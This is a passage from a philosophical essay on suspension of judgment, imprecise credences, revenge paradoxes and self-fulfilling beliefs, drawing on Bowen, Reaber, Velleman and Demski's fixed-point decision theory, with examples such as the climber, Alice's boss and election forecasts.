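Bowen proposes that a rational person should suspend judgment about G. Assigning G a probability of 1/2 does not represent suspension, because 1/2 is a definite degree of confidence. A learner with P(G) = 1/2 is exactly as confident of G as it is that a fair coin will land heads. And if it knows that P(G) = 1/2, it can infer that G is false.

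Bowen therefore represents suspension by imprecise credences, which replace the single function P with a set of probability functions. For example, every function in the set might give heads 1/2, while their values for G cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The learner is then neither more confident of G than of heads, nor less confident, nor equally confident. Bowen takes the whole set to describe a definite state of mind in which the learner doesn't compare the two sentences, whereas on a common interpretation there is no fact about which function is the learner's. Bowen's proposal changes the coherence requirement less than Caie's does, because each function in the set can still be coherent.

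The paradox may return if a sentence mentions suspending judgment. For example, let β be equivalent to "I suspend judgment about β, or my probability for β is below 1/2".

- If the learner suspends judgment, β is true, and the learner can work this out.
- If its probability is below 1/2, β is true again.
- If its probability is at least 1/2, β is false.

Bowen calls this a revenge problem, a term from the literature on the Liar for a new paradox built from the solution to an old one. She replies that the learner's attitude to such a sentence should be indeterminate. One can represent this by a set of sets of probability functions, with no fact about which set describes the learner. A further sentence can then mention indeterminate attitudes, and Bowen answers it by going up another level. As with Tarski's hierarchy, there is no last level, so the solution never covers every sentence at once.

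*Belief and rational indeterminacy* (2021) considers a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe that this sentence is true". It argues that the rules of rationality may be indeterminate, leaving no fact about which beliefs a person is permitted or required to have.

Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, raises a different objection to imprecise credences. Suppose a mind reader measures your attitude to A, which may be a range of probabilities, and then fixes the chance of A accordingly. Suppose also that an attitude counts as stable if the resulting chance falls within your range. The mind reader can choose a chance outside any range narrower than the full one, from 0 to 1, so only the full range would be stable. If you know how the chance depends on your attitude, you would then have to be completely noncommittal about A while knowing its chance exactly. Imprecise credences are usually meant for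 people who don't know the chances, so they seem unsuited to this case.

A learner facing λ doesn't need to suspend judgment, because it can condition on the teacher's answer. Suspending judgment is more useful to the teacher, which would do so by staying silent and thus avoid a wrong verdict on λ. A learner that notices the silence can still conclude that λ is false, since λ is true only if the teacher answers no.

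### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

Some beliefs help to make themselves true. In an example that Bowen adapts from William James, a climber in the Alps can escape only by jumping across a chasm, and he jumps better the more confident he is. If he assigns probability x to succeeding, his chance of success is x. In Greaves's example, confidence has the opposite effect. Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence, so if she assigns probability x to being promoted, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

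Reaber treats such cases generally. Let f(x) be the chance of an event if your probability for it is x. If you know both x and f, you know that the chance is f(x). By a principle of David Lewis's, if you know the chance of an event, your probability for it should equal that chance. So a rational person's probability must be a stable value, one where x = f(x).

| Case | Chance if the probability is x | Stable values |
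|---|---|---|
| Alice and her boss | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| The climber | x | every value from 0 to 1 |
| A boss who promotes Alice exactly when x is below 1/2 | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | none |

Unlike Alice's first case, the climber's has no clear answer, because any probability he assigns to success would match his chance of success. Accuracy favours 0 and 1, since he is then sure to be exactly right, but it seems odd for rationality to require an extreme opinion, and he would prefer 1 to 0.

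Conditioning isn't a reliable guide in such cases. This example adds numbers to Reaber's argument. Alice doesn't yet know about her boss. She thinks that if she finds out, there is a 99% chance that she will panic and assign probability 0 to being promoted, which would make her promotion certain, and a 1% chance that she will settle on 0.5. Her probability of being promoted, given that she finds out, is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. If she finds out and conditions, her probability becomes 0.995, and her actual chance of promotion falls to 0.005.

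One might object that what Alice learns should include how she reacts to it. Reaber replies that she could then no longer use conditioning to work out how to react. This problem doesn't arise for a learner that conditions on the teacher's answer to λ, because its reaction doesn't affect whether λ is true.

On a view close to the philosopher David Velleman's, the climber could simply choose to believe that he will succeed. Velleman's critics insist that beliefs must rest on evidence. Reaber leans towards Velleman, because it is hard to see what purpose the critics' rule would serve when any of the stable beliefs would be accurate. In Reaber's example, the king of Mars asks you each morning how likely it is that a certain prisoner will be executed, and then has the prisoner executed with that probability. You might try to predict the outcome at first, but after many mornings you might come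 to think of yourself as deciding it.

Demski's post *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", treats choosing among stable beliefs as a decision and recommends the one with the highest expected utility. The climber should then be certain of success, and the king's adviser should be certain that the prisoners he wants to save will live. This differs from ordinary wishful thinking because the chosen belief is accurate once the person holds it. But it relies on the climber being right about f. If his chance is really 0.3 however confident he is, he will jump with unfounded certainty, perhaps when he could have waited for help.

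A rule for choosing among stable values doesn't help when there are none, as with the boss who applies a sharp threshold. Reaber considers the suggestion that one should then choose an x as close as possible to f(x), but there may be no closest value. If f(0) = 1/2 and f(x) = x/2 for every other x, the gap between x and f(x) can be as small as you like but never reaches a minimum. Reaber's deeper objection is that if you know the chance of an event, it makes no sense to assign it any other probability, however small the difference.

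Reaber suggests that real people may never face such a dilemma, because nobody can measure a state of mind exactly. Suppose the boss can only judge Alice's confidence roughly, so that her chance falls steadily from 1 at x = 0.49 to 0 at x = 0.51. Then 0.5 is stable. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous f has a stable value. This doesn't help an ideal learner with G, since G compares the exact probability with 1/2 and involves no measurement. It might help a real learner, which can't observe its own probabilities exactly either.

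Continuity isn't always enough when the timing matters. Suppose the boss reads Alice's probability on Monday and Tuesday, and sets her chance to the difference. If she has the same probability on both days, her chance is 0, so 0 is the only value she can consistently keep. But if Monday's reading is 0, her chance equals Tuesday's reading, so she can consistently hold any value on Tuesday. If she expects on Monday that her probability will be 0.7 on Tuesday, she should expect a chance of 0.7, so her 0 on Monday was a mistake.

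A teacher whose announcements influence events has to solve the same kind of problem. Reaber recalls work from 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and by Herbert Simon, on whether a public election forecast can be correct. Suppose a forecast of x for a candidate's share of the vote leads to an actual share of 0.6 − 0.2x, because voters sympathise with the underdog. A forecast of 50% then comes true, so a learner can safely adopt it. A teacher that ignored its own influence might have announced 60% and been wrong.

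Neither yes nor no is a stable answer to λ, so no such choice is available. Both answers are stable for τ, the sentence equivalent to "the teacher answers yes to τ". The same is true of some practical questions. For example, if a teacher's prediction about whether a nervous student will pass an exam determines how hard the student works, either prediction can come true. A teacher that follows Demski's rule would give the answer whose results it prefers, and that answer would be correct. The learner would then be relying on the teacher's preferences as well as its judgment, and couldn't tell from a perfect record of correct answers whether those preferences were good.
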